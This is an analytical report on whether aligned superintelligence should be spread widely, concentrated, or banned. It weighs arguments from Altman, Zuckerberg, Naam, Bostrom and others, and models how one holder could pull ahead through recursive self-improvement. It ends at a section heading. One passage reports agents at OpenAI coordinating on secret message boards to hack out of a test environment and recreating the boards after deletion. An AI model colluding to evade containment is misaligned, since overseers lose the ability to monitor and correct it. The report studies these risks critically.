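# Spreading aligned superintelligence widely, as an alternative to monopoly and to a ban

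## What is being proposed, and what is it an alternative to?

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Segal estimates in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that it could be as little as three to five years away if models keep improving with size, data and computing power. Many laboratory heads believe they will, but other researchers are more skeptical. Some company heads and writers now propose that, once developers can make such systems do what their users want, very many people, firms and states should be able to direct them independently. This report calls that wide distribution. Its supporters offer it as an alternative to monopoly, in which a single actor or tight coalition controls all superintelligence, and to prohibition, an enforced ban on building it that is either permanent or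 lasts until stated conditions are met.

Suppose a laboratory has a superintelligence that obeys whoever operates it. If the laboratory keeps the system for itself, it might out-invent every competitor and break into any computer network, and the outcome for everyone else would depend on the character of the people in charge. It could instead share the system, so that rival firms, hospitals, ministries and private individuals each have something comparable. Dominating the others would then be much harder, but among millions of holders a few will want to build a weapon. Governments could also have forbidden the laboratory to build the system at all. Nobody would then dominate or attack others with superintelligence, but the world would go without the medicines it might have invented, and the ban would depend on catching anyone who broke it.

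### Terms

"Singleton" is often used to mean monopoly, which can mislead. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) uses it for a single ultra-powerful AI whose safety depends on how well its builders designed it. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses it more broadly for any world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top, including a democratic world federation. Someone who fears that a small group will capture the future could therefore still want a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

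The monopolist does not have to be a company. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government, while routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%. Nonplus describes the inputs as gut estimates, so the figures are more useful for showing where the concern lies than for measuring the risk.

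An aligned system reliably does what it is meant to do, but this definition leaves open who decides what that is. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says he wants AI to act on "what we collectively really want". Mark Zuckerberg, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), wants agents that share each person's goals and values instead of the company's. Such agents are user-aligned, meaning that they serve the goals of whoever is using them. The two ideals conflict when a user wants something that most other people would forbid.

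Bostrom separates two problems. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people and institutions empowered by such AI to use it for the common good. The dispute over wide distribution is mostly about the political problem, and it is sharpest when both sides grant that engineers have solved the control problem.

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. If cancelling one dollar of attack takes ten dollars of defense, defenders need ten times the attackers' budget to break even. A technology is offense-dominant when defense against it is impossible or far more costly than attack. The fact that most people are decent is reassuring only if we know this balance, because it determines how much they would have to outspend attackers.

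### Four forms of wide distribution

People who favor wide distribution can have quite different arrangements in mind. In practice, these differ in who can direct a system, who can change it (for example, by retraining it or removing its refusals), and who can switch it off.

| Form | Who can direct it | Who can change it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights: the developer publishes the model's learned parameters | Anyone with the hardware to run it | Anyone with the hardware and skill to retrain it | Each holder, for that holder's copy; nobody, for all copies |
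| Hosted access for everyone: the model stays on its owner's computers | Every user, within the owner's limits | The owner | The owner, for one user or for all |
| Several competing laboratories | Each laboratory and the customers it accepts | Each laboratory, for its own model | Each laboratory, for its own model; customers can go to a rival |
| Several states | Each government and those it authorizes | Each government, or firms under its authority | Each government at home; abroad, only by agreement, sabotage or force |

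Publishing a model's weights transfers the most control, and the transfer is permanent because a developer who later finds a danger cannot recall the copies. But this does not make everyone equal. As Bostrom points out, once everybody has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are computing power and data, so the owner of a large data center can run many copies where a hobbyist runs one.

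Hosted access can reach billions of people while one company keeps the power to alter or withdraw the system. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* makes this point about Altman, whose account of decentralized power covers access for end users but not competition among providers. OpenAI could stay a central provider and still say it is decentralizing power. If there is only one host, the arrangement is a monopoly, even if access is widespread.

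Competition among laboratories gives users alternatives, but it may leave the decisive choices with a few executives. Spreading superintelligence among several states has a similar weakness, because computing power is concentrated in a few of them. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI-cluster performance and China had 15%. The European Union, India, Japan and others want to control their own AI systems, but Segal doubts that they can if development keeps requiring enormous amounts of energy and capital. If weaker states instead rely on systems hosted by firms, those firms could cut them off in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

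Most actual proposals mix the forms. Zuckerberg's has hosted personal agents, some open models and several laboratories whose models hold different values.

### From OpenAI's founding to 2017

In May 2015 Altman considered all three options in an email to Elon Musk, reprinted in *Elon Musk and OpenAI* by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails. He thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. A nonprofit, he suggested, could arrange things so that the technology "belongs to the world".

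That December the two became co-chairs of a new nonprofit laboratory, OpenAI. Its founding statement, as it now appears on the company's site, calls for AI to be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). On the day of the launch, Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced a version that ended "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase a day later.

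The founders explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. In a passage excerpted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*, Musk said he wanted each person to have an AI as an extension of themselves, rather than "a large central intelligence that's kind of an other". Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and act together to restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a situation in which one AI was vastly superior and nothing could counteract it.

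Scott Alexander answered within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests and so wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and provide a lead. If Dr. Good publishes everything, that lead disappears, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and run it on a supercomputer. Openness thus lets the most careless person in the world set the pace. Alexander expected the damage to be worst in a "hard takeoff", where AI goes from animal-level to superhuman ability within weeks or months, leaving no time to correct mistakes.

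Much of Alexander's essay is about the control problem, and Alexander conceded that OpenAI's model makes most sense if progress is slow and AI is easy to control. But part of the essay still applies if alignment works. If progress is slow, Alexander argued, governments will notice a company growing too strong and break it up, so there is little need to give the technology away. If progress is fast and the systems still obey, Dr. Evil becomes a real threat and should not receive the research. The slow-progress argument depends heavily on governments, and it does not help if the would-be monopolist is a head of government.

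On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent the essay to Musk and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, according to court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. On his reading, "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. Musk answered "Yup". A few weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

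An early OpenAI mission page promises to spread the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI in all areas) as widely as possible, whereas the founding statement spoke of distributing AI itself. In a reply to a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI (2024) cited the exchange as proof that the mission never implied open-sourcing AGI. The change in wording matters because a monopolist can share AI's benefits without distributing AI itself. Musk, for one, wanted to prevent a monopoly. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes his dread of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

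In August 2016, Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people disagreed about openness both within AI safety research and outside it. Bostrom's paper was the first careful analysis of the debate. Bostrom granted the founders' main point, that openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the future, but openness also makes the race closer. If the control mechanism takes six months of extra work after the rest of the AI functions, a team with a long lead has time to finish it, but a team with close rivals would be overtaken by someone less careful.

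Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would restrain one another for humanity's benefit. Systems built from shared code may share a flaw, and competition among humans did little to protect other hominid species. Without a state strong enough to police the AIs, the balance among them might not last. These objections weaken if every system really obeys its user, but another remains. If some technology turns out to favor attack, such as a cheap engineered microbe with no affordable defense, the chance that someone uses it rises with the number of independent actors who have it. Bostrom judged that openness would, on balance, worsen the political problem from the standpoint of avoiding existential risk, but he called his whole analysis tentative.

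The paper also identifies a drawback of Sutskever's plan to start open and close later. A policy of openness is not a credible promise to share if its owner can reverse it.

### The return of the idea

In June 2025 Altman again proposed wide distribution, now as the second of two steps: first solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country. That November he said he hoped for "way more good AI that can counteract the bad", as Axios' *Sam Altman on the promise and peril of AI* (2025) reported, which is nearly the answer Levy got ten years earlier. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says that either a handful of companies will hold the power of superintelligence or people will hold it "in a decentralized way". The same text reserves the right to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which a company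 can do with a hosted service but not with weights it has already published.

Zuckerberg joined the debate in July 2026 with an article in *The Wall Street Journal*, followed in August by the longer essay. Battelle (2026), in *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, discusses the article alongside recent warnings from Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir that the leading laboratories cannot be trusted with the power they are gathering. All of these men have commercial interests, and each prefers a form of distribution that suits his own. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist outside the big laboratories, also argues for broad access. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls concentration of power the greatest risk. He had conceded in July that a world of many AIs would see accidents and malicious use.

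### Four conditions

If wide distribution is to be safer than a monopoly and make a ban unnecessary, four things have to be true at once.

1. **Power stays spread.** There has to be a balance of power, meaning that no actor can overcome the others because the others can together resist it. The obvious threat is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating loop. A small lead could then grow into a monopoly even if everyone started level.
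2. **Defense keeps up with attack.** Defenders must be able to cancel what the worst-intentioned holders attempt, at a price they can pay and before the damage is done. Outnumbering the attackers is not enough if the technology is offense-dominant.
3. **The systems obey acceptable orders.** A purely user-aligned system would help a poisoner as faithfully as a doctor. Somebody has to set limits, and whoever sets them for everyone holds some of the power that wide distribution was meant to disperse.
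4. **Rival holders do not fight.** States or firms of similar strength may deter one another. They may also attack early, because each expects the other to be stronger next year.

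## Why would spreading superintelligence be safer than concentrating it?

Advocates of wide distribution give four main reasons: no single set of values can serve people who disagree, unchecked power has rarely stayed benevolent, independent systems can expose one another's errors, and competition spreads the gains. These reasons are independent of one another. The arguments about values and abuse of power are objections to monopoly, and they count against a ban only if enforcing it would itself concentrate power. Naam takes that danger seriously and calls the proposed remedies for misuse a risk factor for totalitarianism.

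### Disagreement over values

"Humanity is not a monoculture," Zuckerberg writes in Meta's August 2026 essay. People would make different trade-offs on important questions, so a single superintelligence would have to put some values ahead of others. Zuckerberg concludes that it could not be benevolent to everyone, however well engineers built it. If each person directs a separate system, nobody has to decide what the best life is for everyone else.

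*Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, by elsiejang1, summarizes a related academic argument. Some values are incommensurable, meaning there is no common scale for trading one against another, so no utility function (a single numerical score for outcomes) can represent them. Adding up individual preferences also leaves out what communities care about as communities. On this view, a system that maximizes one score would misrepresent the values of even a single person.

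The premise is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish the conclusion, because a single authority does not have to rule on everything. A liberal state, for example, lets its citizens choose their own religion, work and friends. The builders of a single superintelligence could give it similar restraint, or let the public choose its values. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed in September 2025, hopes for something like this, with international agreements on AI development, hardware that can verify them, and democratic processes for deciding what superintelligent systems should value. He puts the chance of this future at 25 to 30%.

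Having many systems does not resolve the disagreement either. If one town wants to dam a river and the next town wants it to run free, each town's user-aligned superintelligence will argue its side expertly, but somebody will still have to decide. Wide distribution takes that decision away from the AI's designers and leaves it to courts, elections and markets, which is an improvement where those institutions work. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore much stronger for private matters, where people can make different choices, than for matters where they have to share one outcome.

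### Abuse of power

Naam argues mostly from history. In the July essay, he says that plural societies have been the most resilient and have done the most for people's welfare and freedom, while too much concentration of power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. He says anyone who thinks AI is an exception has to provide extremely strong evidence, and that hypothetical scenarios do not count. His view also draws on his family's experience. He was born under a dictatorship in Egypt and left at three, and his father learned how much the government had lied only by reading uncensored books in America.

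The company heads say similar things. Zuckerberg said in an interview quoted in Axios' *Zuckerberg* that he worried more about centralization than about any of the specific risks that others raise. According to a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, Altman told a YouTube interviewer in July 2026 that the central struggle of the AI era is between AI authoritarianism and freedom, and that every historical trade of freedom for safety had been a net loss in the long run. The second claim is too strong, because quarantine laws and restrictions on who may own plutonium also trade freedom for safety, and few people regret them.

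*Liberty by Design* explains why a monopoly may be even more dangerous than history suggests. Companies, governments and armies now need human labor, so a ruler depends on people who can refuse to fire, stop collecting taxes or walk out. Once AI does this work, power may rest with the leaders alone, and a commander with a fully automated army could seize a country without persuading any soldiers. Perfectly obedient machines would make this possible because they would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse.

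It is less clear that wide distribution would solve this problem. A personal superintelligence might help citizens spot a plot, organize against it or challenge it in court, but it would not restore soldiers' power to refuse orders. If the army's machines obey one commander, citizens need either a force that can resist the machines or limits on the orders they will accept, and giving everyone a personal superintelligence provides neither.

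Naam's historical examples also prove less than he wants. He mentions the printing press, the internet and cell phones, which spread widely and, on the whole, improved people's lives. But the plural societies he admires distributed votes, books and property while keeping armies under a single command and restricting access to explosives and pathogens. In a comment on the July essay, a reader named Rod Deyo asked people to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. History gives good grounds for dividing political authority and for letting information technology spread. But the record of past tyrannies cannot settle the question in dispute, which is whether superintelligence is more like a printing press or more like a weapon.

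The record of twentieth-century tyrannies is even weaker evidence against a democratic world federation, because those regimes had no working courts or elections to restrain their rulers.

Naam said he would change his mind if he came to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Taken literally, this describes a system that runs out of control. It excludes a terrorist who gets a pathogen design from an obedient model, because the model isn't acting by itself, and a pandemic that kills 50 million people, because that isn't extinction. So evidence of misuse, which is what most troubles critics who grant that alignment works, might never meet his condition. Naam may not intend it so narrowly. His answer on misuse is that every technology ever invented has caused damage, but this depends on the assumption that the damage from AI will stay within the range of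 past technologies.

### Catching errors

A monopolist's superintelligence might have a flaw that its owner misses or prefers to hide. Naam would like the whole community to use their AIs to check one another's. Zuckerberg wants laboratories with different values for the same reason.

Spreading superintelligence could be safer because several systems can catch flaws that one would miss, but the benefit depends on how often they miss the same flaws. Suppose five reviewing systems each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If 5% of flaws instead fall in a blind spot that all five share, and each system still misses 20% overall, this chance rises to about 5%, more than 150 times as high. Adding another thousand reviewers with the same blind spot would not bring it below 5%.

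So the benefit comes more from variety than from numbers. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make a related argument about science in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. Drawing on formal results about complex systems and on research into organizations, they expect deep breakthroughs to come from groups of AI agents that think in different ways, rather than from a lone superintelligent agent. But one company could run such a group, so diversity among agents is an argument against monopoly only when combined with a point about incentives. A monopolist can bury an embarrassing flaw that a rival would have a strong incentive to publish.

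Wide distribution might not bring much diversity, because billions of people could each have a personal agent while nearly all the agents ran on a few underlying models. Kokotajlo expects only a handful of superintelligent systems, which would in effect control everything from armies to the information people see. A team at Google DeepMind expects more variety in its paper on "distributional" safety, which elsiejang1 also describes. The strongest models are expensive and more capable than most tasks require, so the market favors many cheap, specialized agents that work together. Bostrom's worry about shared code would still apply if developers built these agents from the same few models.

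Spreading capability quickly can also make errors harder to catch. Zuckerberg notes that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, and he wants the law to protect distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Copying helps weaker firms keep up, but it can make companies' models more alike and so less useful as checks on one another.

The calculation also suggests that a few independent systems provide most of the benefit, since a second independent reviewer already cuts the 20% miss rate to 4%. This is compatible with Naam's ranking, in which several competing laboratories with closed weights carry far less risk than one, and open weights are better still. Someone who cared only about catching errors could be content with half a dozen serious rivals and some outside researchers with good access, which is far short of superintelligence for everyone.

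### The lawyer and the security expert

In one of Zuckerberg's thought experiments about the balance of power, only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone has such a lawyer, he argues, justice becomes fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better representation than the other.

A court is a favorable setting for this argument because it has two sides, a judge and fixed rules, and each side uses its lawyer mainly to answer the other's. Even there, equal access does not guarantee an equal contest. Suppose the merits of a case are evenly balanced and your chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the strength of your representation and *b* is the strength of your opponent's. If yours is three times as strong, you win 75% of the time. If both sides get a tool that makes their lawyers 100 times better,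 your chance is 300/(300 + 100), which is still 75%. The tool removes your advantage only if it replaces the lawyers, so that both sides have equally strong representation.

Zuckerberg evidently has replacement in mind. But Meta plans to offer a free version and auction additional computing power. If more computing power produces better legal arguments, the richer side regains its advantage. If more thinking stops improving a brief past some point, the free version may be good enough, in which case Zuckerberg is right.

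The superintelligent security expert is a harder case. Zuckerberg says that if only one person had such an expert, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, all systems would become more secure because the AI would harden and update them. But attackers would have the expert too, and it could find the same flaws for them. Everyone ends up safer only if finding a flaw helps the people who want to fix it more than the people who want to exploit it.

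Zuckerberg expects this in the long run because he thinks superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would leave an attacker's expert with little to find. Before then, having a capable model protects code only if somebody uses it to look for each flaw, then writes the fix and installs it in time. On the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, Altman discussed the serious flaws that AI models had recently uncovered in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. People had known for a while that models were getting good at such work, he said, but "just hadn't really used them to go look at everything out there".

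Zuckerberg's policy proposals are more cautious than the thought experiment. He wants laboratories to give the government early versions of new models so that its engineers can patch critical systems, and he expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models. These advantages could well keep people safe, but equal access for everyone does not create them.

Zuckerberg also has no similar thought experiment about a superintelligent biologist. On biological and chemical weapons, he asks governments to limit the production and distribution of harmful materials and to approve new treatments faster. He seems to recognize that giving everyone the same design tool would not protect people by itself. The thought experiments are persuasive where both sides of a contest can use a tool equally well, or where defenders benefit more from it. They assume that one of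 these conditions holds, which needs evidence in each case.

### Competition and the gains

In Zuckerberg's remaining thought experiment, a single firm with superintelligence outcompetes every other firm. If everyone has it, many more people can start companies, small firms can do what now takes large ones, and customers can choose among many firms. Zuckerberg also expects more invention, because outsiders such as the Wright brothers have made many major advances.

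The argument for competition is mainly about prosperity, but it also bears on safety, because people who have their own income and several suppliers to choose from are harder to coerce than people who depend on one. With competition, nobody has to rely on a monopolist to tax itself and share the proceeds generously, though in principle it could.

Giving everyone access does not determine who gets the gains, though. Zuckerberg says computing power will always be finite, and he expects Meta's auction to direct it to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what bidders can pay, so a drug company would outbid a patient with a rare disease, and the money would go to whoever owned the data centers.

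Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, make this point about Southeast Asia, where data centers, reliable electricity and digital skills are very unevenly spread. They recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidized access to Facebook in developing countries in much the same terms, and judge that Facebook benefited most.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralized AI for decades, accepts Zuckerberg's goal but sees a problem with relying on a single host. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that Goertzel distinguishes a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system itself. Meta's users might be able to check one another and still be unable to check Meta. Rival suppliers would help, so the argument from competition supports open weights and many laboratories better than it supports a single generous host.

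### Altman's trillion AIs

Altman also opposes a single superintelligence, but his alternative differs from Zuckerberg's. In the October 2026 conversation on Cheeky Pint, he said he would rather see "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes the remark and reports that Altman thinks society is remarkably robust because many people collaborate and keep one another in check. Altman had worried that AI was heading toward one centralized mind, but the rise of teams of agents has made him more hopeful.

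In Stanford eCorner's *Smart AI and Society* (2024), Altman answers a question about the fear of superhuman machines by saying that society is already smarter and more capable than any individual in it. The idea resembles his answer to Levy in 2015.

Zuckerberg would give everyone access to very strong systems. Altman prefers individual systems that are only a little better than people, so nobody would have far stronger ones. In late November he and OpenAI's Greg Brockman went further and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Zuckerberg has written that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk. He also did not join Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei when they called in September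 for "pacing" AI development (Yank-Jacobs, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*).

Limiting how capable each system can be would give a malicious user less to work with and people a better chance of following what their machines were doing. But Altman's trillion is the number of AIs, and both that figure and his earlier talk of decentralized power leave open how many companies control them.

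The ceiling on each agent's ability also does not limit how many agents one holder can run. A million tireless AI engineers, each slightly better than the best human, might together achieve what Altman fears from one far stronger system. Whoever owned the most computing power would keep the advantage, as with open weights.

Somebody would also have to enforce the ceiling, which Altman appears to accept. In October he described to OpenAI staff three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A Chinese account of that report, Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), lists them as an international regulator modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the leading laboratories, and a single firm so far ahead that it can stop everyone else. Altman rejected the single firm and leaned toward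 the regulator, which would inspect models once they passed a certain capability level. He also said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for others to agree. His version of wide distribution therefore includes a partial prohibition, with many AIs below a certain capability level and an enforced limit on what anyone may build above it.

### Does a balance among people control the machines?

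In *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a reply to Zuckerberg in Platformer, Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg has redefined AI safety as a matter of who holds power, when it is first a matter of whether anyone controls the systems. Newton points to OpenAI, where agents recently set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking their way out of a test environment, then made new ones after the company found and deleted the first. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause on advanced AI, also asks why Meta thinks that it or anyone else could control something so much more capable than people (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

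Both advocates and critics can have commercial ties. Platformer notes that Zuckerberg's policy requests, which include faster data-center construction and legal protection for distillation, match Meta's business interests. OpenAI sells access to agents and would gain from a world with a trillion of them. Among the critics, Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with both companies. These ties don't determine whether the arguments are sound, and people without such a stake share some of them. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open-source AI, although only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

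Zuckerberg answers the concern about control by arguing that many agents with different owners would check one another. In his view, the most dangerous course is for a laboratory to train a powerful model and keep it to itself, where no other system can check it. He adds that people will not trust agents that act against them. If billions of people are using and scrutinizing personal agents, somebody must already have solved alignment to individual users.

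The inference from popularity is weak, because mass use is good evidence only about behavior that users can see, such as whether an agent books the right flight, and not about what the agent would do if it could escape notice. The message boards are some evidence against the other half of the reply, since many agents there cooperated to evade control instead of exposing one another. Those agents all belonged to one company. Agents with rival owners could behave better, but we would need evidence that they do.

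Naam would say that the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. That has been harder to say since agents began breaking out of their test environments, although what they have done so far is nowhere near the extinction risk that he says would change his mind. Altman concedes more, because he does not treat having many AIs as a substitute for alignment. By Parekh's account, he thinks that sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) works up to a point and that monitoring a model's internal activity goes somewhat further, but that people will eventually need real confidence that the models are aligned with those who run them and want humans to stay in control.

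Solving alignment would remove most of this objection, but an obedient system in the wrong hands could still cause a harm that society cannot learn from and correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton complains that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle such a harm. Naam could fairly answer that a permanent dictatorship would be just as hard to undo. On biological risk, Zuckerberg says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy", which is sensible as long as society can survive the first one.

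## Would power stay spread out, or would one holder pull ahead?

Many superintelligences can keep one another in check only if none becomes stronger than all the others combined. Zuckerberg describes in the Meta essay how one might. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, a laboratory that doesn't let its system spend substantial computing power on doing so will fall behind. A system that worked on its own efficiency might get a hundred times as much intelligence, or more, from each gigawatt. It could then be stronger than all the others combined while using a small fraction of the world's hardware, and become the single superintelligence he wants to prevent.

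### How small a share would be enough?

Suppose one actor controls a share *s* of the world's computing power and uses it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else. Its effective computing power is then *ks*, compared with 1 − *s* for everyone else combined. The actor has more than the rest combined when *ks* > 1 − *s*, or equivalently, when *s* > 1/(1 + *k*).

| Efficiency relative to everyone else (*k*) | Share of hardware needed to outweigh the rest | Strength of an actor with 5%, relative to the rest |
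|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.05 to 1 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.11 to 1 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 to 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 5.3 to 1 |

In Zuckerberg's example, *k* is 100, so the threshold is 1/101, or about 1% of the world's computing power. An actor with 5% would have an advantage of roughly five to one. If twenty laboratories split the world's computing power equally, each would have 5%, and the first to make the discovery could overpower the other nineteen.

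Real shares are far less equal. Segal reports that the United States has 75% of AI-cluster performance. If American actors worked together, they would outweigh everyone else even if they used their hardware less than half as efficiently. China, with 15%, would need to use its hardware about 5.7 times as efficiently to match the rest of the world. Neither country is a single actor today, because competing firms own most of this hardware, but a government could change that by taking over its firms' data centers.

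The condition also favors the defenders by assuming that they all join forces. If only a fraction *c* of the remaining computing power goes into resisting the leader, the threshold falls to *c*/(*k* + *c*). If that fraction is a quarter, an actor with no efficiency advantage needs just over 20% of the hardware instead of 50%. Wide distribution could make the fraction small, because billions of people with personal agents may take longer than a few rival laboratories to notice the danger and agree on a response.

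### How a lead of months could grow

An efficiency advantage would most likely come from a head start, with one laboratory having made improvements that the others have not yet found. If efficiency multiplies by *g* each year and the leader is *t* years ahead, the leader is *k* = *g*^*t* times as efficient as the others.

Estimates of *g* vary with what researchers measure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computation needed to recognize images at a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better model design, based on small language models trained with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025.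 Multiplied together, these gains come to about 1.9-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, though *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) still treats computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

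Even if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a three-month lead makes the leader only about 1.6 times as efficient as its rivals, and it would still need 39% of the world's hardware to exceed their combined effective computing power. A hundredfold efficiency advantage would require a lead of more than two and a half years. If progress continues at anything like its recent pace, Zuckerberg's scenario is very unlikely for a small actor.

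Recursive self-improvement could widen the gap in efficiency between two laboratories even if the leader's head start stayed the same length. Suppose both follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and efficiency doubles every six months. The leader is always 1.4 times as efficient, however long the race lasts. Now suppose each improvement speeds up the research, so that the first doubling takes six months, the next three months, the next six weeks, and so on. After four doublings the leader is almost five times as efficient as the follower. After nine, just before the end of the first year, it is more than a hundred times as efficient. No real process could keep this up for long, but a few such doublings would turn an ordinary commercial lead into a much more dangerous one.

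Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks this autumn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that the company has progressed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured this on material from its own codebase, so the figure may partly reflect a focus on code.

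These rates are far from producing a hundredfold advantage. If the pace of efficiency gains doubled, two years of sixfold annual gains would take one year, and a three-month lead would make the leader about 2.4 times as efficient. The important question is whether the speed-up causes further speed-ups. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

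### What could slow the leader down

Karthik Tadepalli doubts that AI caused so much of Anthropic's acceleration. Researchers need hardware to test their ideas, and Anthropic had good reason to add hardware as AI made its researchers more productive. After accounting for this, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. One model in the post makes software progress proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI multiplied a laboratory's research labor by 100 but its hardware stayed the same, progress would speed up about 12.6 times. A 100-fold speedup through labor alone would take more than 4,000 times as much labor. On this model, a lack of hardware holds back a small laboratory with brilliant AI researchers, while a large laboratory with more hardware gets more progress from the same researchers.

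Opinions differ on how soon such limits will matter. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is.

Large gains on one task can also mean modest gains overall. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, quoted in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, reports that the speed-up Claude achieved on one kernel-optimization task (making a low-level program run faster on its chips) rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year. If that program took up half of a system's running time, making it 52 times as fast would only make the whole system about twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

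Many efficiency improvements do little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures, in which one design raises efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson concludes that this weakens the case for runaway progress through software alone, but probably not by much. It matters more for who could pull ahead, because an actor with 1% of the hardware might never get the full benefit of a method that works very well for an actor with 20%.

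Finally, thinking a hundred times as much does not make concrete set or clinical trials finish a hundred times as fast, so a leader that needed new factories or a larger army would give others time to react. It would face fewer delays in anything it could do over a network, such as breaking into computers or manipulating markets, and it could use the money to buy more hardware. The overtaking condition treats the leader's share, *s*, as fixed, but it would probably grow if the leader succeeded.

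### Zuckerberg's remedy

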